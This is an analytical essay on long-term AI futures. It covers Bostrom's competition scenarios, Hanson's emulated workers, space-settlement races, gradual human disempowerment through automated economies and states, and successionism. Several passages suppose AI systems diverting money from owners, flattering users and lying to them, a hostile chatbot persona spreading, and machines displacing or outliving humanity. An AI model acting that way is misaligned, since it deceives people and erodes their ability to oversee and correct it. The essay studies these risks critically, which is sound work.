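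The effect doesn't apply to everything on the optimist's list. If living standards had stagnated since 1800, people would still have been around to notice, so the gains since then are some evidence that progress isn't just luck. But Bostrom's second objection applies to these gains too. Even if all past progress was bound to happen, the conditions that produced it may not last. Minds like ours spread because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, and some other kind of mind may do better in the future.

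### The Mindless Outsourcers

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploading:

1. Some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds.
3. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads.
4. Uploads start renting abilities instead of keeping their own. A woman who rarely does her accounts rents an arithmetic module when she needs one. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module that reads her goals and runs her life.
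5. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people like to grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient, so they lose ground.
6. Eventually there are only modules and groups of modules, trading with one another.

Each step saves the woman money, and nobody forces her to take it. The society she helps create may be far richer than ours and contain more intricate structures, but it may have nobody in it whose welfare counts. Bostrom compares these structures to companies and states, which most people value only because they serve human beings. When a company stops being useful, its owners can dissolve it without wronging it. A society made up entirely of such things, which Bostrom later called a Disneyland without children, would in a sense be uninhabited.

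He doesn't object to minds that run on silicon, as long as they are conscious. But he worries that the modules might not be, because competition selects only for efficiency.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people instead of buying every task from outsiders because finding outsiders and bargaining with them costs money. Minds might stay whole for a similar reason, for instance if an arithmetic module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. Bostrom accepts that this might happen but sees no strong reason to count on it. Keeping many abilities together in one mind may be best only for brains, which, unlike software, can't copy a skill or send large amounts of data directly to one another.

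### All work and no fun

In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but have nothing worthwhile to experience. People enjoy jokes, love, games, dancing and friendship for their own sake, and a taste for these things helped our ancestors. But in future, the most successful minds might do nothing but drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", as Bostrom puts it.

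Two limits on population growth have helped people avoid this so far. Few people want as many children as possible, and pregnancy and childhood are slow. Even the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, averaged only about nine children per woman. Economies have therefore been able to grow faster than populations, and average income has risen.

Uploading would release both brakes. A copy is an adult with all the skills of the original, ready to work or copy itself again at once. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. If output doubles every *a* weeks and the population doubles every *b* weeks, then after *t* weeks

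income per head = starting income × 2^(t/a − t/b)

Suppose output doubles every four weeks, which is already thousands of times faster growth than any country has managed, and the population doubles every week:

| Weeks | Output | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 4 | 256 | 1/64 |
| 12 | 8 | 4,096 | 1/512 |

An upload's income would fall from $100,000 a year to about $195 a year after twelve weeks. In practice the fall would stop earlier, because copies have to pay for the computers they run on. If that cost $1,000 a year, average income would fall to that level in about nine weeks, and after that the population could grow no faster than the economy.

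The new uploads would also work and raise output, but probably not in proportion to their numbers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that workers need other things to work with, and some of these are slow to build. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. If workers multiply faster than the things they work with, each extra worker adds less output, and wages fall.

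Uploads that copy themselves could become the majority even if most uploads didn't want copies. If one in a million copied itself every week, its copies did the same, and the rest never did, the copiers would outnumber the rest after 20 weeks. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't help for long either. A civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light has to travel for twice as long to reach eight times the volume, while a population that doubles every week grows eightfold in three weeks.

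Many poor people have good lives. But an upload that earns just enough to keep running can't take an afternoon off to paint unless painting makes it a better worker.

### Could art and play survive as display?

Much of what people enjoy looks useless, yet it has survived millions of years of competition. One explanation is that it advertises a person's good qualities, much as a peacock's tail advertises fitness. Only a fit peacock can carry such an extravagant tail, so the tail is hard to fake, and peahens have evolved to find it attractive. A good joke or a difficult dance may similarly show a quick mind or a healthy body. If future minds also have to prove their quality to one another, they might keep art and play, and perhaps even consciousness, for that purpose.

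Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. There may also be ways to prove one's quality that use fewer resources. A bank considering a loan looks at the customer's accounts, not at his watch, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly. Finally, a signal has to use up resources, but it doesn't have to be worth anything in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth in public. Display might survive as this kind of destruction rather than as something people value, such as song.

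### The case for a singleton

If competition leads to a terrible outcome, people could try to stop dangerous kinds of mind from arising. Error-correcting codes would prevent random copying errors. But minds also change as they learn and combine in new ways, and preventing every such change would mean freezing society. Bostrom is also sure that some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

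Bostrom prefers to change the financial incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds. Uploads would then outsource only where it saved the most, leaving room for everyone else. Bostrom doubts that people who value art and leisure could protect them in a free market just by paying for them. More efficient rivals might rob these people or manipulate the law against them. Their descendants might gradually come to want other things. And even if a million people want conscious life to continue, each may leave the others to pay for it.

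One country can't solve the problem alone. Suppose two countries start with equal output. One puts growth first and doubles its output every four weeks, while the other protects leisure and doubles its output every five weeks. After a year the first has six times the output of the second, and after two years about 37 times. The second country might give up its policy as soon as its leaders foresaw this gap.

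Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in this way. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. It could leave most things alone and still step in when a new kind of mind threatened to crowd out other kinds.

A singleton can protect art and leisure because it has no rivals, but for the same reason a bad singleton could last forever. A dictatorship today can lose a war or fall behind its neighbours, and its subjects can sometimes flee. A world dictatorship would have no neighbours to defeat it, outcompete it or take in its refugees. Bostrom concedes that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now. Creating a singleton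 to prevent a whimper might therefore cause a crunch, such as the stable world government of *Brave New World*.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad it would be to lose the competition. Minds that keep their leisure might die out, or they might live on in the same numbers while others took over an ever larger share of the universe. Bostrom counts even the second outcome as a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported many more good lives. Someone who cares mainly about those who already exist could tolerate that outcome, and would have less reason to accept a world government to prevent it.

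### Hanson's world of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world much like the one in Bostrom's arithmetic and finds a good deal to like in it. An "em" is an emulated brain, or upload. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before anyone builds other machines with human-level minds, and uses standard economics and other sciences to work out what follows.

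Employers copy their best workers as often as they like. By the time 1,000 people have agreed to a scan and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments, nearly all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. The economy doubles every few weeks. Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Much of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start in the morning and end or retire when the task is done. According to Hanson, ems regard a spur's end as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but those who own property grow rich.

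Hanson thinks ems have good lives. They spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds and never suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain. There are enormous numbers of them, and productive people tend to be happier. He asks readers who dislike this world to look at it from the ems' point of view before rejecting it.

The ems might not be much like the readers, though. Most would be copies of the best few hundred humans, Hanson writes in a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Caplan also thinks Hanson's efforts to calm readers backfire. In one passage Econlib quotes, Hanson correctly points out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived on near-subsistence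 wages, but most people are glad their families no longer do.

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book, fears that employers would also change the copies. An employer could remove an em's interest in sex and keep the em permanently on something like a stimulant, until it thought only about its task. Alexander sees almost no difference between that world and an economy of machines with no people in it.

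*Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply, argues that this would be bad for business. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and love and friendship help people form useful relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander has a demanding job and still writes long essays, so he is the kind of worker an em economy would copy with little change.

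This is a good reason to expect the first ems to be recognisably human, but it means they would keep each human trait only while it was useful. If breaks raise output, ems get breaks until someone finds a mind that doesn't need them. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry. After 22 such savings, the winning em would use less than a tenth of the original's computing power, and it would be surprising if nothing of value had been lost. Hanson argues that brains are too complicated to be reorganised very much during the em era. But he also expects that era to last only a year or two by the calendar, and in his reply to Alexander he offers no assurances about the long term.

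### Would people let consciousness disappear?

In response to the fear that unconscious competitors will take over, the blogger Peter McCluskey thinks the danger depends on how people would stop being conscious, or lose whatever else they value most.

If people would lose consciousness in one clear step that everyone could recognise, anyone who cared about it could refuse to take that step. If people gave it up as soon as it became inconvenient, McCluskey would doubt that they had really valued it. He compares them to people who feared that cameras would steal their souls but stopped worrying once cameras became useful. But competition can make people give up things that matter a great deal to them. A baker who opens on Sundays to keep up with competitors may value free Sundays as much as ever.

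McCluskey worries more about losses in millions of tiny steps. A mind that gives up a millionth of what it values to double the rest gains greatly from the trade, and it can make the same trade again and again. But changing an existing em would probably make it only slightly more efficient, so he expects the new kind to spread slowly enough that others could wait until it made up 1% of the population and then act. Governments similarly keep drunk driving to a tolerable level without banning alcohol.

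How fast the new kind would spread depends heavily on the size of its advantage. If it grew 1% a week faster than everyone else, it would take almost nine years to go from 1% of the population to half, but less than seven weeks if it doubled every week relative to everyone else. McCluskey accepts that waiting wouldn't work if uploading itself destroyed consciousness, because unconscious uploads would have a large advantage over biological people.

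Acting in time would also require worldwide agreement. Countries agreed to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer, but their record on carbon emissions and nuclear weapons is less clear. Inspectors would have to be able to examine almost any software and understand it well enough to detect cheating.

### Can good values wait?

Perhaps minds with good values could compete as hard as everyone else and wait until the competition ends to enjoy what they gain, like a doctor who works long hours for thirty years and then retires to paint.

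In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness as such. Instrumental convergence applies to good goals too, so someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people should be just as eager to survive and gather resources as someone who hopes to fill it with copies of himself.

Machines could plan over centuries and copy their values exactly. Selection would then favour patience, because the machines that cared most about the future would gain the most influence over it. Christiano says history looks different because animals can't plan that far ahead and parents can't pass on their values reliably. A fox has cubs because of its drives, not because it is planning for later generations.

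Suppose two families differ in patience. Each starts with $1 million and earns 5% a year after inflation, but one reinvests everything while the other spends half its return each year. After a century, the first family has about $131 million and the second about $12 million. If the first family is saving to build hospitals, that generous aim doesn't slow the growth of its wealth.

The researcher Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to settling space. He imagines two civilisations that set out at the same time. One wants to create rich and happy lives, while the other, the Locusts, wants only to spread as fast as possible. Both use probes that build copies of themselves. The first civilisation must also instruct its probes to start creating happy lives once they have claimed the most distant galaxies they can reach. Shulman estimates that this extra instruction might slow the probes by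 one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, their rivals would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

Even that tiny handicap would eventually be decisive if the race never ended. But the race has to end, because the universe is expanding and probes can reach only a limited number of galaxies. Probes could also check their instructions against spare copies, which would make them very unlikely to lose the plan on the way.

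This is the best answer to Bostrom's scenarios, because it accepts the competition and still leaves room for what people value. However, everyone who lives before the competition ends might have to live like Bostrom's joyless workers. Someone also has to build machines with good and stable values before competition erodes those values. A reader raised this problem with Christiano, adding that such machines might be less efficient than messier rivals. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the move to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle it, putting the chance between 50% and 90%.

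### Competitors that only want to grow

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests this answer. He assumes that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but he doesn't think this settles the question. A parent can hire a security guard much stronger than she is to protect her children, and very capable machines could likewise compete on behalf of human values. Carlsmith asks whether people who hold those values would still be at a disadvantage because of them.

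Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. The bakers could agree to close on Sundays, and he is fairly hopeful that advanced technology will make such agreements easier to reach and enforce.

The second problem arises when a rival doesn't see the waste as waste. Carlsmith borrows the example of the locusts to show this. Suppose that burning up a galaxy lets a probe reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would agree to a treaty against this, because it wants to turn the galaxies into paperclips. Locusts would refuse, because all they want is to consume resources as fast as possible. A civilisation with good values could keep up only by burning its own galaxies too, which would leave it no resources for happy lives.

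Shulman's estimate covers only the resources needed to carry an extra instruction, not what a civilisation would lose by refusing to burn galaxies. He considers burning separately and expects it to bring less and less benefit as the reachable universe fills up, so a patient civilisation could copy the locusts early on and stop well before the end. How much would be left depends on the physics of space travel and on whether a galaxy is easier to attack or defend. A reader of the talk put the chance that defence is easier at about 80% and estimated that ignoring the locusts would mean losing about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so sure about wars in space.

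He also lists more familiar disadvantages. A rival may be willing to lie, steal, or use methods that cause great suffering. Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, whom a rival can ignore. They may also stop to ask whether they are doing the right thing while a less thoughtful rival presses ahead.

Carlsmith admits that the locusts are a slightly unfair test, because he picked the most awkward rival he could think of, and such a rival may never exist. But competition could still push minds in that direction, since an organisation that values growth for its own sake needs no other reason to grow. Christiano had noticed this about existing organisations too, though he blamed poor planning and hoped that better planners would catch up.

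A world of locusts might not be worthless. They would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, and consciousness may come with any mind that can reflect on itself. An audience member suggested, more optimistically, that markets reward goodness because sellers compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money. An unconscious machine that wanted staples could trade profitably with one that wanted paperclips without making anyone better off.

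Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require a lot of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like values, and he finds this frightening. He compares it to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The restraint could be narrower than Bostrom's taxes and subsidies, because it would leave most kinds of mind alone. But someone would have to find the locusts while they were still weak and distinguish them from minds that were merely ambitious.

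## Could people lose their influence while the economy and the state keep working?

People could lose control of the future long before anyone uploads a mind or sends probes to other galaxies. Ordinary companies and governments could bring this about by handing machines one job and decision after another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference the same year.

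Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, culture and government. It doesn't require a sudden leap in what AI can do or a machine that seeks power.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people. A supermarket stocks food because its customers have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even the worst governments of the past needed farmers and soldiers, which limited how much harm they could do before they collapsed. That limit would disappear if machines did the farming and fighting.

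### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues put the share paid to workers at about 60%. So people do much of the economy's work, and most of what they produce is for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. But AI could compete for nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

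Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker in minutes and run it all night, and they owe it no minimum wage. A firm that waits for a manager to approve every purchase may lose business to one that lets an AI decide. People would also stop preparing for jobs they expect to lose. A student who expects AI to translate better than she can by the time she graduates won't spend four years learning to translate. Employers then find fewer good translators and have another reason to buy AI. Rising wages wouldn't reliably show that jobs are safe, because in one simplified model wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

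Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people would have a fiftieth of their former share. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, so a family could afford endless virtual entertainment but not a home.

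### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to keep and spread them, so those that do their followers serious harm tend to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. A doctrine that AI systems wrote, spread and discussed among themselves wouldn't decline in this way, however much it harmed its human followers.

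An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

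AI could also test stories, slogans and companions much faster than people can learn to resist them. Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to the present position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries they live in.

### The state

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues partly attribute mass schooling and wider voting rights to it. People who work for the state can also refuse orders. In August 1991, the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.

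Automated police and weapons would refuse orders only if someone had designed them to. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it started. Even a well-meaning government might rely on AI to draft its laws, until neither voters nor ministers could understand them without asking another AI. A country that limited its use of AI for this reason would worry about rivals that didn't.

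When people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in the others. Companies that automate early have more money for lobbying and advertising, which the tobacco industry used for decades to shape laws and attitudes. Looser rules then make it easier to automate. People who lose their wages turn to the state for an income, which gives the state power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit calls the usual response to these worries a shell game. People asked about lost wages say the state will redistribute income, and when asked what will restrain the state, they say democratic culture will. Each answer is reasonable on its own but relies on an institution that also needs people less and less.

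### A government that lives on automated firms

A simple budget shows how a government's incentives could change. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) splits government revenue into taxes on wages, capital and consumption. Leaving out consumption and other taxes gives

revenue ÷ output = t_L × s + t_K × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of output that goes to workers, t_L is the tax rate on wages, and t_K is the tax rate on income from capital, such as profits. Imagine a country that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. Automation triples its output while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%:

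| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $1,000 billion | $3,000 billion |
| Wages | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| Tax from wages | $180 billion | $45 billion |
| Tax from capital | $80 billion | $570 billion |
| Total revenue | $260 billion | $615 billion |
| Wage earners' share of revenue | 69% | 7% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise 10% | $18 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Extra revenue if capital income rises 10% | $8 billion | $57 billion |

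Suppose the government has $10 billion to spend. It can improve schools, which raises wages by 10%, or build power stations for data centres, which raises capital income by 10%. Before automation, only the schools pay for themselves. After automation, the schools lose $5.5 billion and the power stations bring in a net $47 billion. The government can easily afford to improve the schools, since its revenue has more than doubled, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so. A general strike would also hardly affect its income.

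Some states already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. They differ widely in how well their citizens fare. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Of every thousand children born in Oman, 159 died young in 1971 and 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the number fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, whose oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, has done better still, but it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil.

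The comparison with oil states supports the claim that oil income lets rulers neglect their people, though fear or good institutions can still make them share it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

AI could weaken both protections. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, and Oman's sultan needed men to police the streets. A fully automated state might not need people for either job. Oil also runs out, which gives a government some reason to educate people for other work. A government that relies on AI might lack that reason, because AI keeps improving.

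In another respect, a state can rely on oil more easily than on AI, because AI profits can be moved abroad and an oil field can't. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a foreign company that runs a country's AI and charges local firms a licence fee. The firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits, and the company books the income elsewhere. In the simulations, corporate tax collected almost none of this money in the long run, while a levy on AI revenue raised far more. A country without AI companies of its own could therefore lose its wage tax revenue and get little to replace it.

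Timing matters too. In the comments on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that also compares AI to oil, one participant quotes the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl on how economies and institutions shape each other. Norway's institutions were in place before its oil money arrived. *Token Taxes* similarly recommends that governments start taxing AI use while they still depend on their citizens and have a reason to look after them.

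### Why aligning each AI with its owner isn't enough

Suppose every AI does exactly what its owner wants. A retailer's AI cuts costs by replacing the staff. A lobbyist's AI wins the retailer a tax break, and a finance minister's AI recommends spending on power stations over schools. A news company's AI holds the former staff's attention with stories on other subjects. The staff have lost their income and much of their power to object, even though every AI worked as intended. Like the bakers who both end up working on Sundays, the owners may not want the overall result either.

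Kulveit disputes the usual answer, that people will have aligned AI systems of their own, because a large company or a government will have built the most capable systems and will decide whose wishes they follow. In his view, an AI that runs a government could serve the state as an institution, in which case the people in office may end up just approving its decisions, or it could serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. These two options leave out an AI that serves citizens through a constitution and the courts, but someone would have to build such a system and make the government obey it.

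In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks people would lose their influence this way by default, even if developers align AI with its makers and users, and he doubts that people would survive for long afterwards.

### Why the authors call it an existential catastrophe

People could lose their influence and still be alive and comfortable. This could still be an existential catastrophe, because they would have lost the chance to choose what to do with their future. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be worldwide and effectively irreversible. They think it could also end in extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes a great deal of land and energy that machines could use for something else.

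The classification depends on whether people could regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of surviving people as permanent only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. A country whose citizens could still switch off the automated ministries and hire human clerks wouldn't qualify, even if they rarely used that power. The classification also depends on what people value. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that a peaceful loss of control needn't be bad if the AIs that inherit the future deserve it as much as human children would.

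### Could people live off what they own?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed criticism. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earn wages, competition among copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving people as the only ones with money to spare. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds.

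Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argued that owning capital wouldn't keep people in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their influence, often without violence. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and landowners had little chance to buy a share of these businesses because many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits.

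Millidge adds a calculation. If a fraction q of the gains goes to newcomers in each round of growth, and the newcomers keep it and do equally well afterwards, the original owners' share after n rounds is

(1 − q)^n

If 1% goes to newcomers each round, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. At 10%, this takes seven rounds. Faster growth would also make each round shorter.

Davidson's reasoning reveals a weakness in the comparison. The industrialists had a legal right to own factories, which AIs do not have. Competition doesn't require giving AIs that right, since an owner can let an AI trade without supervision and still keep the profits. AIs would start to accumulate wealth of their own only if the law let them hold property or if they diverted money from their owners.

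Millidge's point about control is harder to answer. Shareholders already know little about what managers do, and they would know even less about a company run by AIs that think faster than humans and work in industries shareholders don't understand. Ownership might therefore protect people's income better than their influence. Millidge thinks living standards would probably rise.

People would also be more exposed if they lived on income from property instead of wages. Like a pensioner who loses her pension, they might go hungry if they lost that income, because they could not fall back on work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a human economy that continues beside a much faster AI economy, but only as long as the AIs respect human property rights. If nobody needed human work, people would depend on courts and police to enforce those rights, and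 machines might be running both.

Most people own very little, and Davidson expects wealth and power to concentrate in a few hands. He proposes giving everyone money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Without something like this, the disagreement is about whether everyone loses influence or nearly everyone does. That difference matters a great deal for humanity's long-term future, but much less to laid-off workers, who would probably lose influence either way.

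### Would votes and honest advisers be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for holding AI agents liable, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its gains. Kulveit doubts that formal power always brings real power. He points out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it spends them.

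Another commenter replied that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the example suggests an open struggle that people would notice, rather than a slow drift.

AI might also make representation better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI systems could speak for people in lawmaking that they have no time to follow. A nurse could have an AI read every health bill and object on her behalf, instead of voting every few years for a representative who has to guess what she wants. But the article also predicts strong pressure to replace human decision-makers, and describes the law as a key way to keep a place for them.

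Davidson's main reason for doubting that everyone would lose power is that leaders would have good advice. If developers solve alignment, the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could each ask a truthful superintelligence where events were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

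One of the paper's co-authors replied that leaders already choose bad advisers when good ones are available. Leaders might also understand the warning and still accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it likes afterwards. Davidson made the best case he could against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and eventually even the companies' own staff have no honest system to consult. He still thinks this is unlikely, because users would catch an AI lying about anything they could check, and honesty about those things might carry over to things they couldn't check.

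### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that in Kulveit and colleagues' account every feedback makes things worse and hardly anyone fights back. History has involved more conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did.

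Jedlička also doubts that one outcome would spread across the world. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. The three could easily end up with different mixtures of human and machine control.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but resistance can fail. The loom-breakers lost even though mill owners still needed workers, which gave them some leverage. Jedlička accepts that such revolts had only a short-lived direct impact. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still depend on people, so gradual change helps only those who act before that dependence ends. Countries that protect human work would also have to keep up with those that don't, or agree on common rules with them.

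### Would a kind and smooth transition save people?

Raymond Arnold makes a bleaker argument from much more hopeful assumptions in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025). He supposes that early superintelligences are fairly kind, that people learn to control them by experiment, that good defences stop any one system from seizing power, and that the AIs agree to leave Earth alone. But he also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and no single authority emerges. He guesses that most biological humans would still die or die out within 10 to 80 years, though he considers 80 very unrealistic.

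Earth is at risk if some digital minds spread as fast as they can, like Carlsmith's locusts. Once the spare matter in the rest of the solar system runs out, Earth is an undefended supply of it. Arnold expects AIs to think and change hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, the promise to protect Earth would have to last through 10,000 years of AI history every ten calendar years, about as long as people have been farming.

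Arnold illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a video game in which a stranded player builds factories to get home. He tried not to harm the planet's native creatures, but the first oil he found lay under one of their colonies. He spent considerable time looking for oil elsewhere. A less patient player would have destroyed the colony, and one such player would be enough to cause that harm.

"Dying out" here includes people uploading themselves under pressure or changing so much to keep up that they no longer seem human. Arnold accepts that kind superintelligences could prevent all this by setting up permanent safeguards while they were still dominant. They would think so fast that they might well see the danger in time, and they would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. Arnold admits that his dates are guesses, and his argument gives stronger support for the claim that early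 kindness may not last than for any estimate of when it would end.

One reader thought planning that far ahead might do more harm than good. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but could hardly have foreseen everything that followed from them. The reader preferred to deal with problems as they arose, but didn't claim this was likely to work.

### What early indicators show

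The most widely cited measure is labour's share of the economy. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.9% of output in pay and benefits, down from 53.7% in the first, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). That was the lowest share since the official series began in 1947. UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) puts the average for this decade at about 55.6%.

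These numbers seem to conflict with the statement by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. They used a different data series, but the official one has been falling for decades. Analysts at the Economic Policy Institute, cited in McGeever's *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (2026), trace the change to about 1980. Since then, productivity has risen by more than 90% and hourly pay by only 33%. Weaker unions, global trade and older kinds of automation explain much of this, since most of it happened before chatbots existed.

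AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but its effect can't be separated from other causes using this figure alone. Slow hiring is just as hard to interpret. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, but tougher immigration policy has also shrunk the supply of workers.

Labour's share of income can fall without pay falling. The drop from 53.7% to 52.9% would leave total pay unchanged if output grew by 1.5%. More importantly, labour's share measures how income is split between workers and owners, and today the owners are people too. The share would fall towards zero both in Davidson's world, where a few people own everything, and in a world where no human has any influence.

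Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. They also want to track how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major company decisions AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of this loss of influence on a smaller scale, in how people use chatbots. The paper predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win by being more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, people could start to lose influence while every team still includes a person.

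Tax records are another test. In 2022, corporate taxes made up about 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while the imaginary government above gets 93% of its revenue from capital.

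## Would it be a loss if better minds replaced humanity?

Kulveit, Arnold and Bostrom treat the end of human influence as something to prevent, but others would welcome it. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Its supporters think the end of the human species could be a triumph if the minds that came next were better than ours.

### What successionists believe

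The roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined a surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer, called future machines our "mind children". He was less alarmed by them than many people were because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form". Parents usually hope their children will do better than they did, and Moravec thought humanity could hope the same for these machines.

Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest prize for his work on training machines by reward, also compares AI to children. Parents teach their children, he says, but don't treat them "as machines that must be controlled". Kulveit quotes both men in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay that opposes their view. Sutton also argues that succession is bound to happen:

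1. No single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can decide on everyone's behalf to stop.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
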